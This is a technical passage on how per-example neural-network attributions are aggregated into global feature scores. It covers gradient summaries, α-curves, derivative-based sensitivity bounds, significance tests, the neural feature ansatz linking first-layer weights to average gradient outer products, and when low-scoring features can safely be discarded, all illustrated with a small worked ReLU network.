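Cancellation also occurs in real data. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network to predict daily electricity demand in Madrid. The network's slope with respect to temperature was positive in summer, when people use air conditioning, and negative in winter, when they use heating. Engineers had the same problem with the Morris method, which changes one input of a simulation at a time and averages the effects. Campolongo and colleagues avoided it by averaging absolute values instead (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014, *Derivative based global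 sensitivity measures*).

The mean absolute value raises x1's score from 0 to 1 but discards the direction of the effect. It also cannot distinguish a moderate slope everywhere from a steep slope in a few places, so x1 and x3 tie. The root mean square gives steep slopes more weight, so x3 scores higher than x1.

Suppose a feature has slope s on a fraction p of the examples and slope zero on the rest. The slope's mean absolute value is p · s, its root mean square is √p · s and its maximum is s. For x3, p is 1/4 and s is 4. If x3 were active in only 1 per cent of the examples, these scores would be 0.04, 0.4 and 4. With x1 and x2 unchanged, x3 would rank last by the first two rules and first by the maximum. The maximum does not depend on how often the steepest slope occurs, so a single unusual example can determine the score.

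Averaging ranks stops a few examples from dominating the result, but it discards the size of each attribution. Feature x3 ranks third in examples A, B and C and first in D, so its average rank is worse than x2's. It would stay worse even if its slope in D rose from 4 to 4,000.

An analyst can recover some of the lost information by reporting several summaries. Pizarroso and colleagues' software reports the signed mean, the standard deviation and the root mean square of the slopes, which satisfy

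root mean square² = signed mean² + standard deviation²

For x1, the signed mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the mean is zero because positive and negative slopes cancel. For x2, the standard deviation is 0 because the slope never changes. Pizarroso and colleagues interpret a large standard deviation as a sign of a nonlinear effect, but an interaction can also produce one. The slope of x1 · x2 with respect to x1 is x2, which varies across examples even though the output is linear in x1 for any fixed x2.

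### Averages of contributions

Averaging integrated gradients with a zero baseline ranks x1 first. x1 contributes 2, 2, 1 and 1 to the four outputs, whereas x3 contributes only to D. The averages add up to 3, the mean output, because the signed mean preserves completeness, which the other rules generally do not.

SHAP values change the ranking because they compare each sample with the dataset. The large contribution that x1 makes to every sample mostly drops out, leaving deviations of 0.5. Feature x3 gets −1 in A, B and C and 3 in D, so its mean absolute value is 1.5. Half of that comes from A, B and C, where h4 is inactive.

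The signed mean of these SHAP values is zero for every feature, as it is in any network when the same examples serve as both the explained inputs and the baselines. Each pair of examples occurs in both orders, and swapping the two reverses the sign of every score, so the scores cancel. The signed mean therefore gives no information about a feature's importance, but the mean absolute value can.

### Explaining the average input

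Explaining one typical example, such as the average customer, can give different attributions from explaining each sample and averaging the results. The example network outputs 0.5 for the average input, (0, 1, 1), but its average output over the four samples is 3. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give (0, 0.5, 0) at the average input and (1.5, 0.5, 1) when averaged over the four samples.

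The positive and negative values of x1 cancel before they reach the network, and the average x3 is 1, which is below the threshold of 3. The explanation (0, 0.5, 0) is faithful for this average input, but none of the four samples resembles it. The two procedures are guaranteed to agree only if the network is linear over the relevant inputs. Averaging categorical features can also produce impossible inputs, such as a value of 0.3 for a feature that can only be 0 (unmarried) or 1 (married).

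### α-curves

Instead of choosing one rule, an analyst can plot a whole family of them. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, introduced α-curves, which show the power mean of a feature's absolute slopes for every α from 1 to infinity:

M(α) = ((|s(1)|^α + … + |s(n)|^α) / n)^(1/α)

Setting α to 1 gives the mean absolute value, and setting it to 2 gives the root mean square. As α grows, the steepest slopes count for more, so each curve rises or stays flat as it approaches the maximum absolute value.

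| Feature | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 16 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x3 | 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.67 | 4 |

The rising curve for x3 reveals that its slope is much steeper in some samples than in others.

Each α also corresponds to a different limit on small changes to the dataset. If a feature can move by the same small amount in every example, up or down, the largest possible total change in output is proportional to the mean absolute slope. If a fixed total amount of change can instead be divided among the examples, the output changes most when all of it goes to the example with the steepest slope, so the result is proportional to the maximum absolute slope. Every α therefore has a theoretical justification, and the choice depends on the application.

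Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues tested the curves on a formula with eight features, three of which affect the output:

Y = X1² + 2 · X2 + 0.1 · ∛X3

The experiment used 50,000 samples from a standard normal distribution. The root mean square gradient, SHAP values and a method that shuffles each feature all gave X3 little importance. But X3's α-curve rose rapidly above α = 4, because the cube root is extremely steep near zero.

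The slope in X3 exceeds the slope of 2 in X2 only when X3 lies within about 0.002 of zero, which happens in fewer than 1 in 500 samples. Moving X3 from −1 to 1 changes the output by only 0.2. The low SHAP values correctly reflect this small contribution, while the high maximum correctly shows that the output is very sensitive to X3 near zero. The root mean square is also unstable here because the average squared slope is infinite under the normal distribution, so the estimate tends to grow with the number of samples.

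Pizarroso and colleagues also trained a network on records from 442 diabetes patients. As α increased, blood pressure rose from fifth to second place among ten features, while body mass index stayed first. In a network for Californian house prices, longitude and latitude ranked highest, and latitude had the steepest slope anywhere in the data. SHAP gave location little importance. They doubted the SHAP result because a map shows that prices depend strongly on location. However, the map is evidence about the housing market, and the network may use location differently.

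A flat α-curve does not prove that a feature has a linear effect. The curve for x1 is flat even though the network computes the absolute value of x1. Smoothing the corner at x1 = 0 would leave the curve flat, because the slopes at the four samples would still be 1 and −1. Adding the signed mean of the slopes to the plot would distinguish this case from a linear effect.

### Mean squared gradients and variance explained

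Researchers who study simulations call the mean squared gradient the derivative-based global sensitivity measure (DGSM). It is the square of the root mean square in the table and a diagonal entry of the average gradient outer product (AGOP), a matrix built from products of slopes. It is useful because it gives an upper limit on how much of the output's variance a feature explains.

The usual measure of variance explained is the total Sobol' index, which includes a feature's interactions with other features. For feature i, it is the variance of the output as x(i) varies with all other features fixed, averaged over the settings of those other features and divided by the output's overall variance.

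Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, explain how the limit follows from a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function of one variable by its mean squared slope:

Var(g) ≤ C · mean of g′²

The constant C depends only on how the variable is distributed. It is the squared width of the interval divided by π² for a uniform distribution, and the variance σ² for a normal one. Fixing the other features turns the network into a function of x(i) alone, so the inequality applies. Averaging both sides over the other features and dividing by the output's variance gives

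total index(i) ≤ C(i) · mean of (∂f/∂x(i))² / Var(f)

The features must be independent, since otherwise fixing the others would change the distribution of x(i).

Suppose the example network's features are independent and uniformly distributed, with x1 between −2 and 2, x2 between 0 and 2, and x3 between 0 and 4. The output's variance is then 1.5.

| Feature | Mean squared slope | Total index | Upper limit |
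|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0.22 | 1.08 |
| x2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| x3 | 4 | 0.72 | 4.32 |

The limit for x2 means that this feature explains at most 7 per cent of the variance. The other two limits are above 1 and so are uninformative, since no feature can explain more than all of the variance. Kucherenko and Iooss accordingly recommend the measure mainly for identifying unimportant features. It also needs little computation, because finding all the slopes at an input takes about four to six times as much computation as running the model once, however many features there are.

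A feature can have a large mean squared slope but explain little of the variance. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that ranking features by these two measures can give very different results in highly nonlinear models. For example, in the function x1 + 0.1 · sin(50 · x2), with both features uniform between 0 and 1, the mean squared slope is about 12 times as high for x2 as for x1 because the sine oscillates quickly. But x1 explains about 17 times as much variance as x2 because the oscillations are small.

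The signed mean is useful here as well. For normally distributed features, Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, derive a lower limit from it:

σ² · (signed mean slope)² / Var(f) ≤ total index

The two limits are equal when the slope is constant. For the absolute value of one standard normal feature, the slope has a signed mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, so the limits on the variance explained are 0 and 1. The true value is about 0.36. The lower limit is valid but uninformative here because the positive and negative slopes cancel.

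The upper limit can fail when the data has gaps. Roustant and colleagues consider a feature that is uniform on two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. A function can equal 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, changing only in the gap. Its slope is then zero at every possible data point, but the feature explains all of the output's variance. No power mean of the gradients can detect the feature's effect. The Morris method could, because it compares outputs at inputs a substantial distance apart.

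The ordinary Poincaré inequality can fail for heavy-tailed features, even when their distributions have no gaps. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) addresses this by giving different weights to slopes at different inputs, and also aims to tighten bounds that are too loose. *Global Activity Scores* (2025) reports that derivative-based measures identify influential features less reliably than its own scores when the function is noisy or highly variable. Even a good estimate of variance explained doesn't show the direction of the effect, so the survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends adding plots.

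### Testing whether a feature matters at all

A trained network usually has slightly nonzero slopes even with respect to irrelevant features. *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (Horel and Giesecke, 2019) develops a test of whether a feature's mean squared slope is larger than estimation error alone would produce. The null hypothesis is that the true relationship between the features and the outcome has zero slope with respect to that feature everywhere. The test averages the network's squared slopes over the data and compares the result with its distribution under the null hypothesis, which for large samples is a weighted mixture of chi-square distributions.

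They simulated eight independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1, with the outcome

Y = 8 + X1² + X2 · X3 + cos(X4) + exp(X5 · X6) + 0.1 · X7 + noise

Feature X8 has no effect. A network with 25 hidden units was trained on 100,000 examples. The rise in error was also measured when the network was refitted without each feature in turn.

| Feature | Mean squared slope | Rise in error without the feature |
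|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.31 | 0.089 |
| X2 | 0.332 | 0.112 |
| X4 | 0.267 | 0.021 |
| X5 | 0.480 | 0.130 |
| X7 | 0.010 | 0.0035 |
| X8 | 0.000004 | 0.000003 |

Features X3 and X6 behave like their partners X2 and X5. X1 ranks first by slope but behind X2 and X5 by the rise in error. The formula shows that both rankings are correct. The term X1² has an exact mean squared slope of 4/3 and a variance of 4/45, or about 0.089. Leaving out an independent feature raises the squared error by the variance it explains, so the rise in error measures variance explained, while the slope measures sensitivity.

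In 250 repetitions at the 5 per cent level, the test detected all seven relevant features every time. Its false alarm rate for X8 was 35 per cent when Horel and Giesecke approximated the null distribution with a series expansion, and zero when they used a method based on 500 random networks. The second method also worked when they added correlations between features, with a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent. An ordinary test in a linear regression reliably found only X7.

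In a large dataset, even features with little influence can be statistically significant. On 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, the test found only four of 68 features insignificant. The last sale price and the size of the house were both significant, although their test statistics were 1.64 and 0.057.

The test draws a conclusion about the process that generated the data. To find out whether a particular network uses a feature, an auditor can compute that network's slopes directly, and even a statistically insignificant slope affects its outputs. The theory also covers only networks with one hidden layer of S-shaped units and assumes that the data have no gaps. *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2023) estimates the null distribution by shuffling instead. *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks* (2024) extends testing to subgroups and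 single examples. It argues that one average can miss much of a complicated distribution of effects, and proposes a global measure based on quantiles of the single-example results.

### Units and sample size

Slopes, like weights, depend on the features' units, and aggregating them does not remove this dependence. Even average ranks depend on the units, because the ranks come from the same slopes. Multiplying each slope by the feature's standard deviation removes the dependence, but the score then also reflects how much the feature varies. In the example network, x2 would get a score of zero.

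More complicated changes of scale can have stronger effects. Roustant and colleagues consider a function that adds two independent standard normal features, so the mean squared slope for each is 1. Expressing each feature as a percentile doesn't change the output or the variance explained, but it makes the mean squared slopes infinite, because a feature's value changes so steeply with its percentile in the tails.

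Small samples can miss rare effects. If a feature matters in 1 per cent of cases, a random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of including none of those cases, and every aggregation rule would then give the feature a score of zero. In a test by Kucherenko and Iooss with four features, the estimated upper limits could fall below the true indices with fewer than 30 samples. Adding examples usually makes an average more stable, but it can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged.

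### Poor local effects, good separation of features

A score can give the wrong feature contributions for each example and still identify which features matter overall. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright tested scores both per example and overall, using simulated data in which each outcome was a sum of separate feature effects plus noise. The effects were linear, piecewise linear, discontinuous or categorical. The networks had three hidden layers of ReLU units.

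The first experiments measured local effects. For each of 12 features, Koenen and Wright computed the correlation between its scores and its true effects across 1,000 test examples. They repeated each setting 200 times. One experiment compared ways of scaling and encoding equally strong features. Another used four weak, four medium and four strong features, with coefficients of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

Plain gradients failed at this task. For continuous features, their correlations with the true effects were scattered around zero at every effect strength, and for binary features they were often strongly negative. SmoothGrad did no better. Gradient × input did well on linear effects but only moderately on nonlinear ones. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with average feature values as the baseline tracked the true effects in all settings. Expected gradients and DeepSHAP did too, and were slightly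 better for weak and medium effects.

In the final experiment, Koenen and Wright tested how well attribution methods identified relevant features when only 10 of 20 affected the outcome. For each test example, they selected the 10 features with the highest absolute scores and computed the F1 score, which here equals the fraction of selected features that were relevant, because 10 were selected and 10 were relevant. Random guessing would average 0.5. They averaged the F1 score over 1,000 examples and 500 repetitions, and varied the amount of training data.

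Plain gradients now separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly for linear and categorical effects, even with little training data. They also did very well on nonlinear effects when data were scarce, but DeepSHAP and expected gradients did better in large samples. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a single average baseline, which had done very well on local effects, were clearly weaker.

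Both results can hold when a feature has a linear effect. Its slope is nearly constant, so the slope cannot correlate with the feature's contribution, which changes with the feature's value. The slope still distinguishes the feature from an irrelevant one, whose slope is about 0. Contributions can fail to make this distinction when the feature is close to its average. The feature then contributes almost nothing relative to that baseline, so an irrelevant feature with a small error in its score can rank above it. For a normally distributed feature, about 8 per cent of examples lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of the average.

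This does not explain why averaging over many baselines helped, since contributions relative to the whole dataset can also be close to zero. Koenen and Wright suggest that using several baselines may bring the scores of irrelevant features closer to zero, or that a single baseline may shift the scores and disturb the rankings.

The result supports using absolute gradients to screen for relevant features, but the test conditions were favourable. The data had no interactions or correlated features, and the selection used the correct number of relevant features, which an analyst would not normally know. The true effects used for comparison were those of the simulated process, which the networks had learned imperfectly. In the experiment with effects of different strengths, the networks explained 81 per cent of the variance for linear effects and 60 per cent for nonlinear ones, although noise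 accounts for some of the unexplained variance.

Ranking by absolute gradient could fail for a feature that matters only in a small region. Suppose the example network had an irrelevant fourth feature with a slope of 0.01 caused by imperfect training. The ranking would place it above x3 in three of the four samples. Koenen and Wright scored each sample's ranking and then averaged the scores, so they did not test whether a mean or maximum gradient would work better.

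They conclude that differences in baselines cause most of the disagreement between attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the compatible view that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about their quality only if both use the same baseline, path and way of representing missing features. Plain gradients and SHAP values don't meet this condition because they measure different quantities. Comparisons of global scores also require the same aggregation rule, as the example network shows.

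Some errors remain under any aggregation rule. *XAI-Units* (2025) tests attribution methods on networks with known behaviour, including one in which two features conflict. The conflict drives the gradients in the hidden layers to zero, so gradient-based methods give both features a score of zero. The problem was weaker in trained networks, perhaps because they spread the conflict over many units. If the local scores are zero in every example, their mean, root mean square and maximum are also zero, so an analyst has to change the features and rerun the network to find the effect.

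## When does an averaged gradient agree with the weights?

An averaged gradient gives each feature one score for the whole dataset, as a weight-based method does. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, an exact formula relates the signed mean gradient to Olden's score, which multiplies the weights along each path from a feature to the output and adds up the products.

### Weighting each unit by how often it is active

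At any one example, the slope in feature i is the sum of w(i, j) · v(j) over the active hidden units. Each unit adds the same product on every sample that activates it and nothing on the others. Averaging over the samples gives

mean gradient(i) = p(1) · w(i, 1) · v(1) + p(2) · w(i, 2) · v(2) + …

where p(j) is the share of samples on which unit j is active. This is Olden's sum with one extra factor for each unit. In the example network, h1 is active on A and C, h2 on B and D, h3 on all four samples and h4 only on D, so the shares are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0.25.

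| Feature | Olden's score | Mean gradient |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.5 · 1 − 0.5 · 1 = 0 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 · 0.5 = 0.5 |
| x3 | 4 | 0.25 · 4 = 1 |

The shares depend on the biases, which Olden's score ignores, because a unit's bias helps determine when the unit is active. The two scores rank the features in the same order here, and would as long as more than one sample in eight activated h4. If fewer did, x3 would rank below x2 in the mean gradient.

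If every unit is active on the same share of samples, the mean gradient is Olden's score times that share. This happens in a network without biases when inputs x and −x are equally likely, because each unit is active at exactly one of the two. *How Does Orthogonalization Adapt to the Neural Network Hessian Structure?* (2026) uses this fact for normally distributed inputs, where the average slope of a ReLU is one half. The mean gradient is then half of Olden's score. Most trained networks have biases, and real data are rarely this symmetric.

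In a deeper network, the factor for each path is the share of samples on which every unit along it is active. Multiplying the units' separate shares doesn't give this factor, since units often switch on and off together.

### The neural feature ansatz

The formula above covers only the signed mean, in which positive and negative slopes cancel. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed a link between the weights and squared gradients, which don't cancel, in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*. They called it the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an assumption adopted first and checked later). It relates two matrices, each with one row and one column per feature.

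The first matrix is WᵀW, where W is the table of first-layer weights. Its entry for features i and l is

w(i, 1) · w(l, 1) + w(i, 2) · w(l, 2) + …

On the diagonal, where i and l are the same feature, this is the square of the feature's first-layer norm.

The second is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. Each entry is the product of the output's slopes with respect to two features, averaged over the data. Each diagonal entry is therefore one feature's mean squared gradient. *K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) describes the diagonal entries as feature importances and the other entries as measures of how similarly two features change the output.

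Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that after training, WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP. They made the same claim for later layers, with the layer's inputs in place of the features. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, give the more general form that later work uses:

WᵀW ∝ AGOP^α, for some power α above zero

A power of one half means the matrix square root, which gives the AGOP when multiplied by itself. If the ansatz holds with α = 1, each feature's first-layer norm is proportional to its root mean square gradient, so this norm, the simplest weight-based score, would accurately measure average sensitivity. For other powers, the diagonals are less directly related because the power mixes off-diagonal entries into the diagonal.

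Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks and found a median correlation above 0.85 between the entries of the two matrices. For these tasks, they subtracted the starting weights before computing WᵀW, so the result concerns how training changed the weights, which an analyst can't work out from a saved network alone. On four tasks with photographs of faces, the first-layer correlation ranged from 0.970 for detecting neckties to 0.998 for detecting smiles.

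They also tested whether a network used the pixels the matrices highlighted. A network trained to detect lipstick was about 91 per cent accurate, but the diagonals of both matrices highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66 per cent. Replacing the eye pixels selected using the AGOP's diagonal lowered it by 27.22 per cent. This test is better evidence of faithfulness than a correlation between two scores, because it changes the input and reruns the same network. However, it tests the AGOP more directly than the weights, and the two replaced regions may have differed in size.

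### The example network violates the ansatz

For the example network, WᵀW has 2, 1 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The AGOP is

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| x3 | −1 | 0.5 | 4 |

The entry of −1 comes from sample D, where the slope is −1 in x1 and 4 in x3. WᵀW ranks x1 first, while the AGOP's diagonal ranks x3 first. No power α of the AGOP matches WᵀW, because WᵀW is diagonal. If some power of the AGOP were diagonal, the AGOP would be too, and it isn't.

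This network is untrained, so it doesn't refute a claim about trained networks. Rescaling a hidden unit changes WᵀW but not the network's function, so the AGOP stays the same. The ansatz therefore can't hold for every version of a network, and training would have to select one for which it does.

One natural candidate is the balanced version, in which each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal size. In the example network, h3 then has weights of √0.5 on both sides, and h4 has weights of 2 on both sides and a bias of −6. This leaves the outputs unchanged and changes the diagonal of WᵀW to 2, 0.5 and 4, which ranks the features in the same order as the AGOP's diagonal.

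Tansley and colleagues measure agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices are proportional:

| Matrix | Similarity to the AGOP | Similarity to its square root |
|---|---|---|
| WᵀW, network as defined | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| WᵀW, balanced version | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Identity matrix (all features equal) | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Balancing achieves most of the possible improvement. The matrix in the last row treats all the features alike and still reaches 0.84, so a high similarity can be misleading. In one of Tansley and colleagues' own experiments, the similarity was already 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000 afterward.

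### Why training brings the two matrices together

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, begin by splitting the AGOP into the weights and everything else:

AGOP = WᵀKW

The matrix K has one row and one column per hidden unit. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, its entry for units j and k is v(j) · v(k) times the share of samples on which both are active. K therefore depends on the output weights and the units' activity, which WᵀW leaves out. In the example network, h1 and h2 are never active together, so their entry in K is zero and their effects on x1's mean squared gradient don't cancel.

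WᵀW and the AGOP would be equal if K were the identity matrix, but in a trained network K can be far from the identity. Beaglehole and colleagues trained a network on a sum of products of neighbouring features, and WᵀW and the AGOP had a similarity of 0.93 even though K's eigenvalues were very uneven. When they replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the similarity fell to 0.53. The match therefore depends on W and K being aligned.

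Gradient descent tends to produce this alignment. In a network with one hidden layer, each example changes the weight from feature i to unit j in proportion to the prediction error, the value x(i), and the slope of the output with respect to the unit's total input. That slope is v(j) if the unit is active and zero otherwise. A unit that has a large output weight and is often active therefore tends to receive large changes to its incoming weights. K also counts these units most heavily.

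Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the match becomes perfect at the start of training in an idealised case, with an infinitely wide network, high-dimensional inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and outputs that start at zero. They also construct datasets that weaken the early alignment. The argument concerns changes in the weights, and WᵀW reflects these changes only once they outgrow the starting weights. With large starting weights, ordinary training left WᵀW close to the identity matrix. Forcing the first layer to move at a fixed speed brought the similarity close to 1 for every scale of starting weights they tried.

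Balance alone is not enough. Consider a network that outputs x1 and ignores x2:

f = 0.5 · ReLU(x1 + x2) − 0.5 · ReLU(−x1 − x2) + 0.5 · ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.5 · ReLU(x2 − x1)

The first two terms add up to (x1 + x2)/2 and the last two to (x1 − x2)/2, so the total is x1. The slope in x2 is zero everywhere, but both features have a first-layer norm of 2. Balancing the units would shrink both norms equally. Olden's score handles this case correctly, giving 2 for x1 and 0 for x2.

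Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, study when training avoids such solutions. They consider a bias-free ReLU network that learns a linear function from normally distributed inputs. With four or more hidden units, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly without lying along the function's slope. They prove that ordinary training from sufficiently small starting weights still turns every unit's incoming weights towards the slope or directly away from it. For the function x1, the weights on x2 would become negligible, so the norm would be a good guide. The proof covers only linear targets, which can be fitted without hidden units.

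### Proofs for linear networks and a counterexample

In a deep network without activation functions, the ansatz can hold exactly. Tansley and colleagues consider L layers with weight matrices W1 to WL. The gradient is the same at every input, so the AGOP is the product of all the matrices multiplied by its own transpose:

AGOP = W1ᵀ · … · WLᵀ · WL · … · W1

Suppose that neighbouring layers are balanced, which for matrices means that W(l+1)ᵀ · W(l+1) equals W(l) · W(l)ᵀ. One can then replace the innermost pair, WLᵀ · WL, with the corresponding product from the layer below, and repeat until only the first layer's weights remain. The result is

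AGOP = (W1ᵀW1)^L, so W1ᵀW1 = AGOP^(1/L)

With one feature, two layers and weights w and v of equal size, the output is v · w · x. The squared slope is v² · w² = w⁴, and its square root is w², which matches the formula. If the network has a single output, taking a power of the AGOP only rescales it, so each feature's first-layer norm is exactly proportional to its absolute slope.

Layers that start balanced stay balanced under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Layers that start unbalanced need weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, to become balanced. Tansley and colleagues prove that, with weight decay, the mismatch between the AGOP and (W1ᵀW1)^L shrinks exponentially. In their experiments with ordinary training, agreement was best near α = 1/L when the layers started balanced or the decay was strong enough, and deeper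 networks took longer to reach it. Most of these networks ended in a ReLU layer, but the comparison used only the linear part's gradients.

For nonlinear networks they give a counterexample:

f = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2)

The four sign combinations are equally likely. The two hidden units have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so WᵀW is the identity matrix. The slope in each feature is 1 when that feature is positive and 0 otherwise. The paper prints this threshold as 1, but its final matrix is correct for 0. Each feature is positive half the time and both are positive a quarter of the time, so the AGOP has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere. No power of it is proportional to the identity, even though the network computes the target perfectly.

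The ansatz fails here because the AGOP reflects that the features are sometimes active together, while the weights of separate units contain no such information. The feature scores are still correct, because both diagonals give the two features equal values.

In *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Nyström (2026) studies a weaker form of agreement, in which the two matrices need only share their eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix stretches without turning. The matrices share eigenvectors in the counterexample but not in the example network. Nyström concludes that even this agreement depends on conditions within each layer and that training does not always produce it.

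### A rival formula from the end of training

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive a different formula for WᵀW that needs no conjecture. Suppose that training minimises the average loss, which measures prediction error, plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. When training has converged, the pull of the loss on each first-layer weight exactly cancels the pull of the penalty. Multiplying this condition by Wᵀ gives a formula for the whole of WᵀW, whose diagonal is

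norm(i)² = −(1/λ) · average of x(i) · ∂loss/∂x(i)

The right-hand side is an averaged gradient × input score, computed on the loss instead of the output. A feature's norm is therefore large if scaling the feature up slightly would reduce the average error. This holds exactly for any network that uses its first-layer weights only to multiply the features, regardless of its later layers.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared the formulas on image networks with five hidden layers. By the end of training, their formula generally correlated better with WᵀW than the AGOP did, though its correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end. In deep linear networks, their formula reached a similarity of at least 0.999 at every depth, with no exponent to tune. They also used each formula to choose features for a simpler kind of model. Average accuracy over 120 tabular datasets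 was almost the same, at 85.22 per cent with their formula and 85.10 per cent with the AGOP.

The clearest difference came from a dataset they designed to separate the two. The target was

0.02 · x1 · x2 + x3 · x4

and all but about one in 100,000 examples were the input (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input the slopes in x3 and x4 are zero, so the AGOP is almost entirely about x1 and x2. But the network must also fit the rare examples in which x3 and x4 matter, and the larger coefficient requires larger weights. After training, WᵀW had a similarity of 0.994 to their formula and less than 0.068 to the AGOP.

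Both matrices describe this network correctly. The AGOP shows that, for nearly every example, small changes to x3 or x4 have no effect, and the weights show that the network can respond strongly to these features. The same problem occurs, in a milder form, with x3 in the example network.

### When weights can stand in for averaged gradients

The conditions depend on which average the analyst wants.

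| Score from the weights | Average that it matches | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Olden's score | Signed mean gradient, up to a constant factor | One hidden ReLU layer with all units active equally often, or a linear network |
| First-layer norm | Root mean square gradient, up to a constant factor | A balanced linear network with one output; otherwise only approximate, and most plausible after training from small starting weights |
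| Squared first-layer norm times λ | Average of −gradient × input for the loss | Converged training with weight decay |

The middle row is the least secure for ordinary networks. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, Kumar (2026) trained ReLU networks to imitate a network that depended on only a few input directions. The gradients came to align with those directions, but the weights did not always concentrate there. Checking whether the weights and the averaged gradient agree in a particular network requires running it on data, and an analyst who can do that can average the gradients directly. Using the weights instead is most useful when the data are unavailable, but then nobody can check the agreement.

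Even perfect agreement would not show that either score is faithful. In the example network, Olden's score and the signed mean gradient both make x1 look unused, although the network uses it, because both add the contributions of the same two opposite paths, which cancel.

Agreement can also depend entirely on weights that have no effect on the output. Tansley and colleagues add a third hidden unit to their counterexample, with incoming weights of 1 from both features and an output weight of zero. With this unit, WᵀW has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, which is four times the AGOP, so the ansatz holds with α = 1.

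## Can a feature with a near-zero average score be discarded?

Analysts often average attribution scores to drop the features that score lowest. A feature can be safely dropped over a set of inputs if any two inputs in the set that agree on all the other features have the same output. Some function of the other features then reproduces the network's output on the whole set.

Whether a feature can be safely discarded depends on which inputs are in the set. Over the four samples of the example network, an analyst could discard both x2 and x3, because a lookup table on x1 gives all four outputs. Discarding x1 is unsafe, since samples A and C agree on x2 and x3 but have outputs of 2.5 and 1.5. If the set also includes the input (2, 1, 4), discarding x3 becomes unsafe too, because this input differs from sample A only in x3 but has an output of 6.5 instead of 2.5.

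### Gradients that vanish at every data point

Consider a network with one feature and a steep logistic output:

f(x) = σ(100 · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The dataset has two samples, x = 1 and x = −1, with outputs of almost exactly 1 and 0. The slope is about 4 × 10⁻⁴² at both. The mean absolute gradient, the root mean square and the maximum all equal this value, so none of them would identify x as important. Yet without x, the model can only predict a constant, and even 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 for both samples.

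Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 detect the feature, because the path from 0 to each sample crosses the steep part of the curve. The scores are about +0.5 for x = 1 and −0.5 for x = −1, so they cancel in the signed mean, but their mean absolute value is about 0.5.

Plain gradients fail here because the output changes only between the sampled points. If x were spread evenly from −1 to 1, the mean squared gradient would be about 8.3, although a small sample could still miss the steep region around zero.

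Where the Poincaré limit on variance explained holds, a small mean squared gradient justifies discarding a feature. Roustant and colleagues suggest treating a feature as unimportant if this limit is below, say, 5 per cent. Changes in the network's output must also equal the integral of its slope. ReLU and logistic networks meet this condition, but a network built from step functions does not, because its output can jump from 0 to 1 even though its slope is zero almost everywhere.

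### Zero SHAP values at every data point

SHAP values compare outputs at inputs that may be far apart, so they don't have this problem with steep curves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list scientific uses of mean absolute SHAP values, including a wastewater study that picked the top 4 of 32 features and a study of ageing that picked the top 20 of 48. They add that scientists often mention discarding the remaining features but mostly use the ranking to choose which features to examine further.

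A feature can be unsafe to discard even if its mean absolute SHAP value is exactly zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show this with a function of two features whose values lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring, although the function's output changes with that feature. They found the function by linear programming, which works because SHAP values are linear in the function's outputs. They constrained the first feature's SHAP values to be zero on the ring and maximised the difference between the outputs at two points with the same second feature value.

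A ring of four points is small enough to check by hand. Let the data be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally common, and let the network compute

f = x1 − 4 · x1 · x2²

The outputs are 1, −1, 0 and 0, so on the data the output simply equals x1. With two features, the SHAP value of x1 is

SHAP(1) = ½ · [a(x1) − m] + ½ · [f(x1, x2) − b(x2)]

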